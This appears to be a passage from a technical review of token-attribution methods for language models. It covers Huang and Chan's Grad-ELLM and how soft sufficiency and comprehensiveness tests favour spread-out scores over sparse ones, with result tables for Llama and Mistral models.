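More importantly, models with random parameters gave much the same entropies and shares for structural alerts as trained models, so neither measure can have depended much on what the models had learned. Hartog and colleagues suspect that the scores mainly reflect how the notation divides a molecule into tokens. They did not run removal tests, but an attribution that hardly changes when random parameters replace the learned ones is unlikely to be faithful. At least in this setting, a sparse attribution was no evidence that the model was selective, nor did agreement with experts indicate that it used their criteria.

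### Removal tests that penalize sparse scores

The soft removal measures depend on the size of the scores as well as their order. Huang and Chan (2026) show in *Grad-ELLM* that this puts sparse scores at a disadvantage. In their version, soft sufficiency keeps each token with probability equal to its score and otherwise replaces its whole embedding with zeros. The expected number of tokens kept is therefore the sum of the scores. A method with many high scores keeps more of the text, so the model's output changes less.

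The figures for Llama 3.1 8B on IMDb reviews show how much this matters:

| | Expected words kept | Soft sufficiency (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 17 | 0.052 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Value Zeroing sets a token's value vectors to zero and measures the effect on the model's internal vectors. Random scores beat every established method, apparently because they kept about four times as many words as most of those methods. A sparse attribution does badly on this test even if it ranks the right words highest.

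To correct this, Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that their average equals a target π. Every method then keeps the same expected number of words. Suppose two methods score the film review as follows, and the target is π = 0.35, or 1.4 of the four words:

| | Slow | but | deeply | moving | Expected words kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse scores | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
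| Sparse scores, α = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| Spread-out scores | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 2.20 |
| Spread-out scores, α ≈ 1.8 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 1.40 |

Without the correction, the spread-out scores would keep more than twice as much text as the sparse ones. The correction makes both keep the same amount, and the sparse scores are then much more likely to keep "moving". It doesn't change the order of the words, but it makes the sparse scores less sparse, raising their effective number of tokens from 1.5 to 2.7. The corrected test therefore no longer measures the sparsity that a reader would see.

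Huang and Chan repeat the test for 19 targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve. They call the corrected measures π-Soft-NS (for sufficiency) and π-Soft-NC (for comprehensiveness). The table gives averages over five datasets, covering film reviews, yes-or-no questions about a passage, and text generation. Higher is better throughout:

| | Raw attention | Gradient times input | Grad-ELLM | Random scores |
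|---|---|---|---|---|
| π-Soft-NS, Llama 8B | 0.278 | 0.329 | 0.401 | 0.379 |
| π-Soft-NS, Mistral 7B | 0.307 | 0.334 | 0.383 | 0.333 |
| π-Soft-NS, Llama 70B | 0.619 | 0.595 | 0.593 | 0.510 |
| π-Soft-NC, Llama 8B | 0.430 | 0.974 | 1.115 | 1.078 |
| π-Soft-NC, Mistral 7B | 0.354 | 0.401 | 0.491 | 0.548 |
| π-Soft-NC, Llama 70B | 0.416 | 0.372 | 0.420 | 0.377 |

Gradient times input did better than raw attention on the two smaller models but worse on the largest. Neither result is strong evidence for either method, because random scores did better than both on Llama 8B and had the best comprehensiveness of all on Mistral. Huang and Chan attribute the Mistral result to a design that spreads the model's reliance over more of the text. They also argue that the corrected measures don't simply reward spread-out scores, since random scores do poorly on them, but this is hard to reconcile with how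 well random scores did on these two models.

Some of the averages also depend heavily on a few datasets. On Llama 8B, gradient times input leads in comprehensiveness mostly because of two datasets, where it scored 1.77 and 1.83. A score above 1 means that removing part of the text changed the output more than removing all of it, so the change was probably caused by an unusual input rather than by missing evidence.

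A variation of the test supports this suspicion. Huang and Chan stored the attention weights from the intact text and reused them on the damaged text, so that removing words could no longer change the model's attention. Random scores then did much worse on sufficiency than either method. On Llama 8B, they reached 0.482, compared with 0.569 for raw attention and 0.582 for gradient times input. On Mistral, the figures were 0.476, 0.542 and 0.551. Gradient times input still led raw attention, but only by about 0.01 on each model.

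They also ran ordinary removal tests, which depend only on the order of the tokens. They removed or restored 5% of the tokens at a time and tracked how often the model's answer differed from the original. The answer should change quickly under removal (so higher is better) and return quickly under restoration (so lower is better):

| | Removal, raw attention | Removal, gradient times input | Restoration, raw attention | Restoration, gradient times input |
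|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IMDb | 0.257 | 0.193 | 0.085 | 0.129 |
| Llama 8B, yes-or-no questions | 0.239 | 0.296 | 0.189 | 0.101 |
| Mistral 7B, IMDb | 0.272 | 0.195 | 0.086 | 0.107 |
| Mistral 7B, yes-or-no questions | 0.278 | 0.302 | 0.156 | 0.108 |

Raw attention did better than gradient times input on IMDb and SST-2, and gradient times input did better on the questions, for both models and in both tests. The SST-2 result is the opposite of what Ali and colleagues found with a small classifier, where gradient times input clearly beat last-layer attention. Raw attention beat random scores in all 12 comparisons, and gradient times input did so in 11, losing narrowly under removal on SST-2 with Mistral. This makes the tests based on order look more trustworthy than the soft ones. Their results suggest that the more faithful method depends on the task and the model, and that findings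 from small classifiers don't carry over to larger models in any simple way.

Grad-ELLM itself offers a rare chance to vary sparsity while keeping the model and most of the method fixed. For each layer, it scores token i as

Hᵢ = max(0, λᵢ vᵢ · ∂f/∂o)

where f is the logit of the next token, o is the attention layer's output, vᵢ is the token's value vector and λᵢ is a weight based on attention. It then adds up the scores from several layers. If λᵢ were the ordinary attention weight, this would be gradient times input applied to what each token contributes to the layer's output, with negative scores set to zero. But Huang and Chan consider the softmax too peaked, so they rescale the matching scores to run from 0 to 1 and use those instead. This deliberately spreads the attribution over more tokens, including ones that resemble the attended token but received little attention.

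In the tests based on order, the sparser version with ordinary attention weights did better on Llama 8B, averaging 0.284 against 0.269 for removal (higher is better) and 0.158 against 0.175 for restoration (lower is better). On Mistral, the two versions were almost equal (0.270 against 0.271, and 0.176 against 0.174). Huang and Chan accept that spreading the scores is a disadvantage in these tests, since a little noise can easily swap the order of tokens with close scores. Grad-ELLM's lead on the soft measures is also less impressive than it looks, because they chose the best-performing number of layers separately for each dataset and model.
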